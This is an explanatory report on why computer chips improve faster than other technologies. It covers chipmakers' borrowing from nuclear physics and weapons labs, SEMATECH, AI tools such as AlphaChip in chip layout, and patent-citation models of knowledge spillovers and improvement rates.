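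In 1984 Nova's successor began work on an implanter of much higher energy, after IBM ordered two machines that had not yet been built. Physicists could already control each stage of a linear accelerator separately, but only with superconducting parts. The company's engineers realised that room-temperature parts would be enough for chipmaking, which requires much slower ions than nuclear physics does. The company had sold only a handful of the machines by 1994, but memory makers suddenly wanted them in 1995, and hundreds of sales followed.

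### Extreme-ultraviolet light from weapons laboratories

The smallest line a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the machines it partly replaced. Sandia National Laboratories' *Decades of innovation* describes how the light often comes from droplets of tin struck by a laser, and how mirrors made of many thin layers focus it because ordinary lenses will not work.

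Much of the necessary expertise was in three US national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley. According to *Extreme Lithography* (Diefendorff 2000), their scientists drew on technology they had developed for the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, spy satellites and the Hubble Space Telescope. Livermore made the precision coatings for the mirrors and masks, and Sandia assembled the test machine.

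Chipmakers paid to turn this knowledge into lithography. Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997) reports that a consortium of Intel, AMD and Motorola agreed to give the laboratories $250 million over three years, covering all development costs there. The work took longer, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later described it as a six-year, $250 million programme funded by six chipmakers. Factories now use EUV light to make the most advanced chips, the 3- and 2-nanometre generations, according to Berkeley Lab's *EUV Lithography Science*.

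### How competitors came to share the same knowledge

Equipment and materials suppliers want to sell to every chipmaker, so a technique that one chipmaker helps to perfect soon reaches its rivals. In the 1980s, almost all production of 64-kilobit DRAM memory chips used a photoresist from the Japanese firm Tokyo Ohka. Japanese firms now supply more than 70 per cent of the world's photoresist, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Global Leadership and Contribution in Photoresist Materials (Tokyo Ohka)*.

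Suppliers also learned from one another when engineers changed jobs and when companies licensed technology. In the mid-1980s, former employees of two implanter makers, Eaton and Varian, developed a scanning method at a start-up that Varian later owned. Nissin, a Japanese competitor, licensed its magnetic scanner from another company. In the EUV programme, knowledge moved both ways between the national laboratories and industry. Sandia National Laboratories' *Extreme Ultra Violet Lithography (EUVL) Milestone Celebration Background* mentions that researchers at the laboratories were trained in Intel's proprietary methods for reducing risk, and that many of them then moved to other projects.

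The US industry also wrote a National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a joint forecast of what future generations of chips would require. Suppliers can learn from a roadmap which machines chipmakers will need, some years before the chipmakers order them. That lowers the risk of developing the machines and makes it more likely that lenses, resists and implanters for a given generation are ready together.

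SEMATECH was a research consortium that 14 US chipmakers formed in 1987, when they were losing market share to Japanese firms. The US government paid about half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. Each member contributed 1 per cent of its chip sales, up to $15 million. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff, for between 6 and 30 months. At first, equipment makers that SEMATECH helped could not sell the resulting machines to non-members for a year. SEMATECH suspended that rule in 1991, so non-members could buy the machines without the delay. By then it was spending more than half its budget on projects with equipment makers.

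Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared the research spending of SEMATECH members and non-members in a sample of 71 firms from 1970 to 1993, allowing for each firm's usual spending and for industry-wide ups and downs. Membership went with a drop of about 1.4 percentage points in the share of sales spent on research. For the members together, this was around $300 million a year, or about 9 per cent of the research spending of all the firms in the sample. A drop is what we would expect if SEMATECH mainly let its members share results instead of each repeating the same experiments. If it mainly committed them to research that would benefit everyone, their spending should have risen, by at most 1 per cent of sales.

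The estimate is shaky, partly because only 6 of the 71 firms were ever members of SEMATECH. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results and misplaced a decimal point, so that one reported fall of 1.04 percentage points was really 0.01. The fall remained only in the version that gave larger firms more weight, where it was 1.53 points. Twelve of the firms did not make or design semiconductors. With a cleaner sample running to 1998, Flamm and Wang still found that SEMATECH seemed to reduce members' spending somewhat, but the estimates varied a lot and had large margins of error.

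They also objected to the interpretation. A fall in spending shows only that the savings from sharing outweighed any extra research spending the consortium prompted, so there could still have been spillovers. Sharing can also make further research worthwhile, for instance if two firms split the cost of preliminary work that neither would have paid for alone. The best evidence that members valued SEMATECH is probably that they kept funding it after the government subsidy ended in 1996, and contributed more than they had before.

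SEMATECH also complicates how economists measure research effort. If firms stop duplicating experiments, they can spend less while each gains the same knowledge. A measure based on spending would then show less effort behind the same rate of improvement, and part of the improvement would seem unexplained.

### Computers that help to make computers

Chipmaking also relies on its own products, because engineers need computers to design new chips. Nobody could draw a processor with billions of transistors by hand. Engineers describe what the circuit should do, and software converts the description into logic elements, places them, connects them with wires, and checks whether signals arrive on time and how much power the chip will use.

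Chipmaking also relies on computers. When the openings in a lithography mask are smaller than the wavelength of the light, the light spreads out and prints a blurred, rounded shape. In computational lithography, engineers use software to calculate a distorted mask whose blurred image is close to the shape they want. This lets an older light source print finer lines than it otherwise could. Simulation also replaces some physical trials. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Extreme EUV for Chip Manufacturing* (2016) describes work with ASML, the Dutch maker of EUV machines, in which researchers used supercomputers to model how tin emits light when a laser hits it. They aimed to increase the power of the light and reduce the debris from the tin without building every variant.

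Better chips make the tools for designing the next chips cheaper, but the design problems also grow. Price-performance has risen by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so a fixed computing budget buys about 58 times as many computations after ten years. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip grows about 32-fold. If the computing work of designing a chip rises in proportion to its transistors, the budget goes almost twice as far as before. If the work rises with the square of that number, it grows about a thousandfold and the budget falls far short. Some design problems are especially difficult. Placing a chip's large blocks, for example, is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can guarantee the best layout without a computing time that grows extremely fast with the number of blocks. Designers therefore settle for good layouts, and better methods for finding them are worth as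 much as faster computers.

### AI in chip design

Google researchers presented a method for laying out chips in the journal Nature in 2021, and later named it AlphaChip. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error according to a score. The program places the large blocks of a chip, such as memory arrays, on a grid one at a time, then receives a score based on estimated wire length, packing density and wiring congestion. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers in power, speed and area. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google used it for parts of three generations of its own AI processors.

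Chip-design researchers disputed the result. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaChip with human experts and with simulated annealing, a much older method. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements, but sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. The researchers completed each layout with commercial software and measured the chip's power, speed and area, rather than relying only on AlphaChip's own score.

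The first tests by Cheng and colleagues counted against AlphaChip. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), its developers objected that the testers had not pre-trained the program on other chips, had given it too little computing power, had stopped its training too early and had used test designs unlike modern chips. Cheng and colleagues then repeated the tests to address these objections. They started from the pre-trained model that Google had released, collected training data with 256 parallel jobs instead of 26, ran twice the suggested number of training rounds and added designs for 7-nanometre chips. Simulated annealing and the human experts still did better, with far less computing.

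This answers many questions about the public version of AlphaChip but fewer about Google's internal use of it. By November 2025, Google had not released all of the code and data. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told Communications of the ACM that outsiders could not call Google's claims wrong but had not been able to verify them. The layouts in Google's processors show that the method is good enough to use, but not how much it improved the chips, because there is no comparison on the same chips.

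Chip designers now use AI for much more than placing blocks. *Silicon is starting to design silicon* (Shilov, 2026) surveys uses that range from commercial design software to OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño. In September 2026 Synopsys, a leading seller of design software, presented a platform of seven specialised AI agents that work alongside a customer's own models (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Nvidia also uses AI agents in its chip engineering (Burt, 2026, *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*) and runs design work on its own Vera processors (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents*).

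The largest quantified gain comes from OpenAI. Roach (2026), in *This is how AI should be used*, reports that the company developed Jalapeño in half the typical time with AI assistance. This is a gain in development time, whereas Google reported better layouts. The comparison is with the industry's norm, not with the same chip designed without AI, so the halving includes the effect of anything else that made the project quick.

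### How much of this was a spillover?

Successful borrowings are easier to list than failed ones, which leave fewer records. Glavish and Farley, for example, cover only beam designs with at least fifty machines sold. Felch, Current and Taylor, who chart the makers of ion implanters from 1960 to 2013, describe the business as a long history of new ventures, failures and mergers. A list of borrowings in chipmaking alone also can't show whether chipmakers borrowed more than motor-makers did.

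Patent citations give a rough measure of how much technology fields draw on one another. In *Dynamic patterns of knowledge flows across technological domains*, Kim and Magee (2017) counted about 7 million citations made by patents in 29 technology domains. Thirty per cent went to patents in the same domain, 4 per cent to patents in the other 28 domains, and 66 per cent to patents outside all 29. Many of the patents outside the 29 domains may be in closely related fields, such as other electronics, so the 66 per cent can't be read as borrowing from distant fields.

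Kim and Magee also looked for pairs of domains that cited each other more often than chance would predict, given how many patents each had, in eight successive periods from 1976 to 2013. Integrated circuits had such a link with seven other domains in at least one period. Four of these were solar panels, cameras, LEDs and memory chips, which largely use the same semiconductor physics. The strongest visible exchanges were therefore mostly between related fields, not with fields as remote as printing or nuclear physics. Electric motors also had such links with seven domains, including one with permanent magnets in every period from 1980 on. The chip links lasted longer, averaging 5.6 periods against 4.1, but that difference seems too small to explain why chips improved twelve times as fast as motors.

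Citations also miss some of the most important transfers. Photolithography, one of the 29 domains, had no strong link with integrated circuits in any of the eight periods. A chipmaker that buys a lithography machine uses the knowledge built into it without having to cite the patents behind it.

If a machine's price covers all the research behind it, the chipmaker has bought an input, just as it buys electricity. A spillover occurs to the extent that someone else paid for the research, or that the seller could not charge what the knowledge was worth. By this standard, most of what chipmakers took from other fields was part spillover and part purchase. Kodak had developed the photoresist KPR for newspapers, and governments had paid for much of the accelerator and missile-defence research, all without chipmakers in mind, so chipmakers got the original knowledge at well below its cost. The improved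 resist, the factory-ready implanter and the EUV development programme came from chipmakers' demand, and chipmakers paid for them directly or in the price of the product. Zone refining was at first a spillover between fields within one firm, since AT&T paid for both Pfann's metallurgy and the transistor.

Measuring the free part requires knowing what the original research cost, what the adaptation cost, and how the price of each machine compares with what it saves the chipmaker. The price matters most for inventions like EUV lithography, which only ASML sells. If ASML raised its prices by as much as its machines save, chipmakers would gain nothing from the knowledge in them, however many fields it came from. If competition or bargaining keeps the price lower, the difference is a spillover to chipmakers or their customers.

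## How progress in one technology speeds up the technologies that draw on it

Chipmakers borrowed from metallurgy, printing and nuclear physics, but the history does not show how much faster chips improved as a result. One way to find out is to compare hundreds of fields and see whether a field produces new knowledge faster when the fields it draws on are growing fast. In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) modeled this effect mathematically and tested the model on US patents going back to 1836.

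### A model in which each field has its own sources

Basnet and Magee's model gives every field the same pool of ideas. In the model of Pichler and colleagues, each field has its own stock of knowledge and benefits only from the stocks it uses. The new knowledge that field i produces each year is

ΔN_i = θ_i · R_i^α · N_1^(βW_i1) · N_2^(βW_i2) · …

Here N_i is the field's stock of knowledge, R_i is its research effort, and θ_i measures how easy progress is in that field. W_ij is the share of field i's patent citations that go to patents in field j. Each field's shares add up to one and include citations to its own patents. With α = 0.5, a 1 per cent increase in research effort gives about 0.5 per cent more new knowledge a year. If every stock grows by 1 per cent, yearly output of new knowledge rises by β per cent.

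Suppose that research effort in field i grows at a constant rate λ_i. Each stock then settles into growth at a constant rate g_i, which economists call a steady state. A stock can only grow at a constant rate if the yearly additions to it grow at the same rate. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, each multiplied by its exponent, so

g_i = α·λ_i + β·(W_i1·g_1 + W_i2·g_2 + …)

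A field's growth therefore has two parts, one from the growth of its own research effort and one equal to β times the average growth of the fields it cites, including itself. If β is below one, research effort has to keep growing to sustain this growth rate. With a constant number of researchers in every field, knowledge would still accumulate, but by a smaller percentage each year. If β is above one, growth would speed up without limit.

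### Two linked technologies

Pichler and colleagues illustrate the model with two technologies, setting α = β = 0.5. Research effort grows by 2 per cent a year in one (the slow field) and by 5 per cent a year in the other (the fast field).

 If each field uses only its own knowledge, knowledge grows at the same rates as research effort, 2 and 5 per cent.

If each field now makes half of its citations to the other, the slow field's growth is 0.5 × 2% plus a quarter of the sum of the two growth rates, and the fast field's is 0.5 × 5% plus the same quarter. The sum therefore equals 3.5% plus half of itself, so it is 7%. A quarter of that is 1.75%, so the slow field grows by 2.75% and the fast one by 4.25%. The table also shows the result when research growth in the slow field doubles to 4%. The last two rows apply the same formula to a one-way link, in which the slow field draws on the fast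 one but the fast field uses only its own knowledge.

| Links | Research growth, slow and fast field | Knowledge growth, slow field | Knowledge growth, fast field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% and 5% | 2% | 5% |
| None | 4% and 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Both ways | 2% and 5% | 2.75% | 4.25% |
| Both ways | 4% and 5% | 4.25% | 4.75% |
| One way | 2% and 5% | 3% | 5% |
| One way | 4% and 5% | 4.33% | 5% |

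If the two fields are not linked, faster research in the slow field speeds up only that field. If each draws on the other, the same change raises the slow field's rate of improvement by 1.5 percentage points and the fast field's by 0.5, even though the fast field's own research has not changed.

The fast field grows more slowly with links than without them because citation shares must add up to one. When the fast field starts to cite the slow one, it relies less on its own fast-growing stock of knowledge. If outside knowledge added to a field's own knowledge instead of replacing part of it, links would not slow any field down. A safer conclusion is that a field speeds up when its existing sources speed up.

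### What the model implies for chips

In this model, links between fields bring their growth rates closer together. The gap between the two fields is 3 percentage points without links and 1.5 with links both ways. For spillovers to explain why chips improve faster than motors, chipmakers would therefore have to borrow from faster-growing fields than motor-makers do, not just borrow a lot.

In the one-way rows, the fast field grows at 5 per cent whether or not the slow field draws on it, and faster research in the slow field doesn't change that. Likewise, chips don't improve faster when car makers, hospitals and banks build on chip technology, unless some of the resulting knowledge comes back to chipmakers. Some does, for example when engineers use computers to design chips and to correct lithography masks. Wide use could also help by paying for more chip research, which would mean a higher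 λ in the model. But the model takes λ as given, so it can't explain why chip research grows.

Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018), in *Technology networks*, looked for groups of fields that help one another advance, so that each benefits from the knowledge it passes on. They linked two fields when patents in one tended to come before patents in the other, in the same region, more often than expected by chance. The patent record was consistent with a growing group of such fields, and according to Pichler and colleagues, fields inside the group also patented more.

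### Testing the model on 9.8 million patents

Pichler and colleagues found that patenting tended to grow faster in fields that cited fast-growing fields. They used about 9.8 million US patents and 91 million citations, sorted into roughly 650 fields by the patent office's codes. They compared the growth in each field's patents from 2000 to 2010 with the average growth of the other fields it cited in 2000. The relationship also held in other years and has tended to get stronger over time. It disappeared when the researchers redirected each field's citations to random fields, a test they repeated 1,000 times.

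Many patents carry several field codes, which could distort the comparison. A patent with two codes counts partly in each field, so the two fields can seem linked because of how examiners label patents. Pichler and colleagues repeated the comparison with a single main class for each patent and found the same relationship, though with more noise.

They estimated β at 0.85 for growth over one year, 0.93 over five years and 0.94 over ten. These values include the effect of a field's own stock, so they overstate the effect of other fields. If β is 0.9 and a field makes half its citations to its own patents, it grows about 0.8 percentage points faster when all its other sources grow one point faster, which is still a large effect. A high β also makes chips' lead harder to explain, because links pull growth rates together more strongly as β approaches one. If β were 0.9 in the two-technology case,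 and α were 0.1 to keep the unlinked rates at 2 and 5 per cent, the linked fields would grow at 3.35 and 3.65 per cent. Real fields can differ by more than this only because they mainly cite themselves and closely related fields.

Spillovers can also pass through several fields, since a field's sources have sources of their own. By the one-year estimates, five fields, including multipurpose hand tools and emergency circuit protection, would gain more from faster research growth in another field than in their own. All five relied heavily on the patent class for medical diagnosis and surgery, which had the largest total effect on other fields of any class, including those for computing.

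### How well the network forecasts patents

To test the model's predictions, Pichler and colleagues fitted it to data from 1947 to 2002 and forecast each field's yearly patents from 2003 to 2017. The network model's error was on average about 20 percentage points smaller than that of a standard statistical method that extrapolates from each field's own past. An improvement of that size would reduce an error of 60 per cent to 40 per cent. When the researchers also gave the model the actual future growth of each field's neighbours, the average improvement rose to 28 points.

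The network model did better on average, but not in every field. It did better in 63 per cent of fields and significantly worse in 18 per cent when it had no knowledge of the future. With that knowledge, the figures were 86 per cent and 6 per cent.

The 28-point figure is weaker evidence for spillovers than it seems. The gain was largest in 2009, at about 63 points. The results of a field's neighbours that year also reflect any event that affected the whole group, such as a recession or a change at the patent office, whether or not knowledge passed between the fields. The 20-point figure avoids this problem, but some of that gain may come from averaging. The network forecast blends each field's past growth with that of related fields, which can reduce error when the individual records are noisy.

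### Which sources matter, and the special place of computers

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, tested a similar idea with 1.8 million patents. They used citations from 1975 to 1994 to measure how much each field drew on every other field and how many years the knowledge took to arrive. They combined these rates with the number of patents in the source (upstream) fields to predict how many patents each field would produce from 1995 to 2004. Their main tests left out citations within a field.

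Chemical coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology had similar patenting rates in 1975–1984. Nuclear and X-ray technology drew about a quarter of its outside knowledge from electrical measuring and testing, while coatings depended to a similar degree on miscellaneous chemical technologies. Over the next decade, patenting grew much faster in those chemical technologies than in electrical measuring and testing. After 1995, it grew twice as fast in coatings as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

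Acemoglu and colleagues found that upstream patenting explained 55 per cent of the variation in how many patents fields produced. Much of this is because large fields stay large, as Pichler and colleagues point out about such comparisons. When Acemoglu and colleagues looked only at changes within each field, upstream patenting explained 14 per cent of the variation. With more detailed patent classes, a 10 per cent rise in expected patents went with a 3 to 4 per cent rise in actual patents.

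They also reversed the test and asked whether growth in the fields that cite a technology predicts its patenting. It would if demand from users drove invention, or if local shocks affected whole groups of fields. They found that upstream fields, the ones a technology cites, played the central role, which counts against the idea that a technology progresses because others build on it. This counts less against wide use as a cause of progress, since a hospital that buys computers adds to chipmakers' revenue without patenting anything.

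A class's ten most important sources clearly affected its patenting, while its other sources had little or no effect. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that knowledge is neither one pool open to all fields nor locked inside each field. This counts against Basnet and Magee's shared pool, at least over periods of about a decade. Over centuries, knowledge might still spread from field to field until it reached most of them.

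Removing any single field did not change the results, but they depended on keeping at least some of the computer and communication fields. Spillovers may be strongest in computing. A boom in computer patents in the 1990s may also have increased patenting in several related fields at once and produced much of the apparent effect. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) mentions one cause of such a boom. From 1980 on, US courts gradually extended patents to subjects such as software and business methods, and relaxed the standard for novelty. A change like this raises patent counts in several linked fields without any new knowledge passing between them.

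### Similar words instead of citations

Patent citations are an unreliable measure of how much one technology borrows from another. According to *Beyond the front page* (Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues, 2025), the citations on a patent's front page often reflect legal requirements, whereas those in the body of the text are more likely to come from the inventor. Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues instead measured how similar the wording of patents was. They sorted the abstracts of 6.5 million US patents granted from 1976 to 2021 into 128 sectors and scored each pair of sectors on shared vocabulary, giving distinctive words more weight than common ones.

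They then estimated how a sector's patenting, weighted by later citations, responds to patenting in similar sectors. In the long run, a 1 per cent increase in patenting among sectors with similarly worded patents was associated with an increase of about 0.54 per cent in the sector's own patenting. A 1 per cent increase among the sectors it cited was associated with a further 0.11 per cent or so. When they replaced the similarity scores with random numbers, the positive effect of wording disappeared.

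These estimates shrank a great deal under stricter tests. They fell to 0.22 and 0.03 after the researchers allowed for common shocks that affect some sectors more than others, and to 0.12 and 0.01 when the researchers instead allowed for each sector's own patent stock, research effort and number of patenting firms. In the second test, the effect of a sector's own patent stock was 0.88, so by this measure a field's past work matters much more than its neighbours' work.

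Over the whole period, a burst of patenting in similar sectors was followed by no clear response, but from 1995 on, a response appeared within five years and then faded. This roughly matches the finding by Pichler and colleagues that links have grown stronger, but it makes spillovers a less convincing explanation for the fast progress of chips in the 1970s and 1980s. The study does not single out computing, and its average may be a poor guide to computing because sectors differed widely in how much they gained from similar sectors.

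### What chips exchange with other technologies

Among Kim and Magee's 29 technology domains, only 2 to 9 per cent of the 406 pairs had a strong, above-chance link in any given period. Even the strongest pair in 2009–2013, CT and MRI scanners, sent only a little over 1 per cent of their citations to each other. A typical domain therefore has to draw its outside knowledge from many sources.

About two thirds of the strong links in one period had also been strong in the period before. Integrated circuits kept strong links with cameras and solar panels in all eight periods from 1976 to 2013. Electronic computation, the domain that covers whole computers, had a strong link only with memory chips, and only from 1999 to 2008. As with lithography machines, citations don't capture what computer makers gain by buying better chips.

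The technologies that chips draw on seem to have improved faster than those that motors draw on, though the evidence is thin. Among the domains linked with chips, memory chips improved at 0.43 a year and LEDs at 0.36. Among those linked with motors, wind turbines improved at 0.09 and electrical telecommunications at 0.14. But solar panels, whose link with chips is one of the most lasting, improved at only about 0.10. Shared physics may also explain why LEDs, memory chips and processors all improve quickly.

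Kim and Magee also tested whether domains that already have many links gain more new ones, as they would expect if general-purpose technologies acted as hubs for knowledge. This rule predicted new links poorly, even with chips among the 29 domains, although the researchers accept that chips have been very important to the economy.

Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, see semiconductors as more central. They argue that a society that values long-term growth should put more research money into technologies at the centre of the innovation network, such as semiconductors, because knowledge from these technologies spreads widely to other sectors and lasts. This is a reason for governments to fund chip research, but it doesn't follow that chips themselves improve faster, since the benefits go to the sectors that use the knowledge.

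Spillovers among chip firms may be large too. *The Value of Knowledge Spillovers* compares the stock-market value of semiconductor firms in the 1980s and 1990s with the citations in their patents. The knowledge an average firm received from others was worth up to half of what it spent on research. Many of the other firms' patents were probably also about semiconductors, so this result is little help in measuring gains from other fields.

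### Do distant fields help?

Nemet and Johnson (2012), in *Do important inventions benefit from knowledge originating in other technological domains?*, studied US patents granted from 1976 to 2006, using later citations as a sign of importance. Citing patents from outside an invention's own domain was a significantly weaker predictor of later citations than citing closer ones. The difference was even larger in the most-cited categories of technology.

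Nemet and Johnson offer two kinds of explanation for their finding: unfamiliar knowledge is hard to absorb, and the measurements may be at fault. The finding fits the others well, since a class's most useful sources tend to be close to it. In the data of Acemoglu and colleagues, a little over half of the citations that classes made to their ten main sources went to classes in the same broad category of technology.

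But an average over millions of patents can miss rare, important events. Chipmakers took photolithography from printing and ion implantation from nuclear physics only once each, then spent decades improving both within their own industry. Nearly all the later patents would cite work in closely related fields, even though chipmaking had initially depended on distant ones. Nemet and Johnson's evidence therefore weakens the claim that important inventions usually come from borrowing from distant fields, but it does not show that chips could have been developed without such borrowing.

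### From patent counts to better chips

All of these studies predict numbers of patents or citations to patents, not how fast a technology's performance improves. A field that patents faster may not improve faster, since Benson and Magee found no link between patent numbers and improvement rates. Pichler and colleagues list how patenting leads to falling costs as a subject for future research.

Basnet and Magee's formula can be combined with the network model by replacing the formula's shared pool of knowledge with a separate stock for each technology, growing at the rate that the network model gives. Size scaling and interactions between parts could account for perhaps a four- or fivefold lead of chips over motors. To reach the observed twelvefold lead, the knowledge that chipmakers use would have to grow about two and a half to three times as fast as the knowledge that motor-makers use.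 In the two-technology case with links both ways, the fast field's knowledge grows only about one and a half times as fast as the slow field's, even though its research effort grows two and a half times as fast.

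## Whether a technology's place in the patent network predicts its improvement

Christopher Magee's group at MIT gathered patents for technologies whose improvement rates they had already measured, then searched for features of the patents that correlate with those rates. This kind of study provides the most direct evidence on why computing hardware improves so fast, but almost all of it comes from Magee's group and about thirty technologies.

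### Patents that others cite quickly

Benson and Magee tested ten patent measures on 28 technology domains. Most stood for a possible cause of improvement, such as effort (the number of patents) or closeness to science (the share of citations that go to scientific papers). The table gives the correlation of eight of the measures with the improvement rate.

| Measure, averaged over a domain's patents | Correlation with k |
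|---|---|
| Citations received within three years of publication | 0.76 |
| Publication date of the patents cited | 0.72 |
| Age of the patents cited | −0.59 |
| Publication date of the domain's own patents | 0.54 |
| Citations received in total | 0.48 |
| Number of patents in the domain (a total, not an average) | 0.33 |
| Share of citations to scientific papers | 0.20 |
| Breadth of knowledge (citations across domains) | 0.11 |

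The best predictor was how often other patents cite a domain's patents in their first three years. Chance alone would produce so strong a correlation about three times in a million. The average ranged from 1.8 early citations per patent in the lowest domain to 4.6 in the highest, and the fitted line was roughly

k = 0.16 · (early citations) − 0.23

A domain with two early citations per patent should therefore improve at 0.09 a year, and one with four at 0.41. Benson and Magee also made ten random splits of the 28 domains into two groups of 14. The correlation varied little across the 20 groups, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

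Adding the average publication year of a domain's patents raised the share of variation in improvement rates explained from 53 to 64 per cent. The corrected formula that includes the year is in Benson and Magee (2016), *Correction*. The original article rounded the coefficient on the year from 0.0155 to 0.02, which made the predicted improvement rate for an average domain about 9.3 instead of 0.23.

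Newer domains improved faster, but Benson and Magee suspect that survival explains part of this. A new technology that improves more slowly than its established rivals soon loses its backers, so it leaves few patents and nobody records its performance. The new technologies in such a dataset are therefore mostly the fast ones.

Benson and Magee think that important inventions lead to both more citations and faster progress, and they reject the idea that citations themselves cause improvement. Fast growth in patenting would also produce the correlation between citations and improvement, because it gives a new patent many more potential citers in its first three years than it would have in a slower-growing field, whether or not the patent is important.

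### How to calculate patent centrality

Patent centrality measures how often a patent lies on the citation paths that link other patents, compared with chance. It takes account of the whole chain of citations, whereas a simple count gives a citation from a patent that led to a hundred others the same weight as one from a patent that led to none.

Batagelj's *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis* gives the exact count. A patent's score is the number of citation paths that end at it times the number that start from it, with the patent alone counted as a path in both. If patent C cites patents A and B, and patents D and E later cite C, then three paths end at C (from A, from B, and C alone) and three start from it (to D, to E, and C alone), so C scores 3 × 3 = 9. Patent A scores only 1 × 4 = 4 because it cites nothing. A patent that cites nothing and is cited by three patents that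 nobody cites also scores 4. It has one more citation than C but scores lower because it doesn't link earlier patents to later ones.

These products become enormous in real networks, and in some of Batagelj's examples the path counts had more than 20 digits. They also depend on things other than an invention's importance, because a patent from 1980 has had decades to collect paths and inventors today cite many more patents than inventors did then.

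Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, therefore corrected the scores. The calculation goes as follows:

1. For each patent in a domain, take the path counts of the patents it cites, as they stood a year before, and average them.
2. Shuffle the citations in the US patent network at random 1,000 times, and recalculate the same average each time.
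3. Measure how far the real average lies above or below the shuffled ones, in standard deviations.
4. Rank the patent on this figure against all patents filed in the same year, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
5. Average the ranks over all the patents in the domain.

The result, X, would be about 0.5 for a random collection of patents. Electric motors score 0.365, so their inventors mostly build on less central patents in the network. Processor chips score 0.648.

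The shuffling matters because a measure of network position could just be a complicated way of counting citations. *Early identification of important patents through network centrality* (2017) tested this for related measures, which give a citation more weight when it comes from an important patent. Those measures identified significant patents better than citation counts did. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the network but kept each patent's citation history, so it must have come from which patents cite which.

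### Predicted and observed rates for thirty technologies

Triulzi and colleagues tested many patent measures on 30 domains, the 28 from the earlier work plus permanent magnets and hybrid corn. For each measure, they fitted a formula to a random half of the domains and checked its predictions on the other half. They repeated this with many random splits and with patent data ending in different years. The centrality of cited patents was the most reliable predictor and accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in improvement rates, a correlation of 0.8.

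Fitted to all 30 domains, the formula is

k = 1.2 · e^(6.16X − 5.02)

Raising X by 0.1 multiplies the predicted improvement rate by about 1.85. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of k. Converting that line back gives a typical value of k that is lower than the average, and the factor of about 1.2 corrects for this.

For processor chips, X = 0.648, so the exponent is −1.03 and the formula gives about 0.43. Triulzi and Magee's published prediction is 0.436, and the observed rate is 0.363. For electronic computation, meaning whole computers, X = 0.782 and the published prediction is 1.02, but the observed rate is 0.33. The table gives the published predictions for these and six other domains, along with the centrality of each domain's own patents three years after filing.

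| Technology domain | Centrality of cited patents (X) | Centrality of own patents | Predicted k | Observed k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic computation | 0.782 | 0.763 | 1.02 | 0.33 |
| Memory chips | 0.655 | 0.632 | 0.454 | 0.432 |
| Processor chips | 0.648 | 0.639 | 0.436 | 0.363 |
| Optical telecommunications | 0.624 | 0.643 | 0.375 | 0.651 |
| Permanent magnets | 0.504 | 0.478 | 0.179 | 0.048 |
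| Genome sequencing | 0.445 | 0.380 | 0.124 | 0.293 |
| Electric motors | 0.365 | 0.381 | 0.077 | 0.031 |
| Hybrid corn | 0.286 | 0.173 | 0.048 | 0.012 |

The formula is good at telling fast technologies from slow ones. A cutoff at a predicted rate of 0.22 correctly classifies 27 of the 30 domains, all except genome sequencing, photolithography and cameras. The formula is much less exact about the rate itself, with 21 of the 30 predictions falling within a factor of two of the observed rate.

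Much of the correlation also comes from the difference between fast and slow domains. The correlation between X and k is about 0.6 among the 17 slow domains but only about 0.3 among the 13 fast ones, a value that could easily arise by chance with so few domains. The formula therefore explains why chips are in the fast group better than it explains their place within that group. It also explains only part of the gap between chips and motors, since the published predictions have chips improving 5.7 times as fast as motors and the observed ratio is about twelve.

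The error for electronic computation is much larger than the rates suggest because it compounds over time. At the predicted rate of 1.02, performance would double every eight months and rise about 27,000-fold in ten years, compared with 27-fold at the observed rate. This is the error even though the data used to fit the formula included electronic computation. When the formula is fitted only to the other 29 domains, the predicted rate rises to about 1.2.

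Part of the problem is that the curve is exponential, so a moderate difference in X becomes a large difference in k, and no other domain has an X above 0.68 to show how the curve behaves there. Something about computers themselves probably also contributes. Computer designers draw on more central patents than chip designers do, yet computers improved slightly more slowly than chips. Computations per second depend heavily on the chips inside the machine, so knowledge from other areas can't push the speed of computers far ahead of the speed of chips. Many computer patents are probably also about things that don't increase raw speed, such as handling data or connecting devices.

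More recent data don't match the formula's prediction for electronic computation either. In the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues, even the fastest-growing measure of Nvidia's data-centre processors has a k of only 0.48, about half the predicted value. This k is fairly close to the formula's 0.436 for processor chips, but that prediction is for transistor counts.

### Extending the formula to 1,757 technologies

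Singh, Triulzi and Magee then applied the formula to almost every technology with US patents, in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. According to MIT News, they sorted the patents into 1,757 domains using overlaps between the US and international classification systems. The average predicted rate was 19 per cent a year, close to the observed median of about 15 per cent in the 30 domains. The domains with the fastest predicted improvement were mostly based on software, with rates of up to 229 per cent a year.

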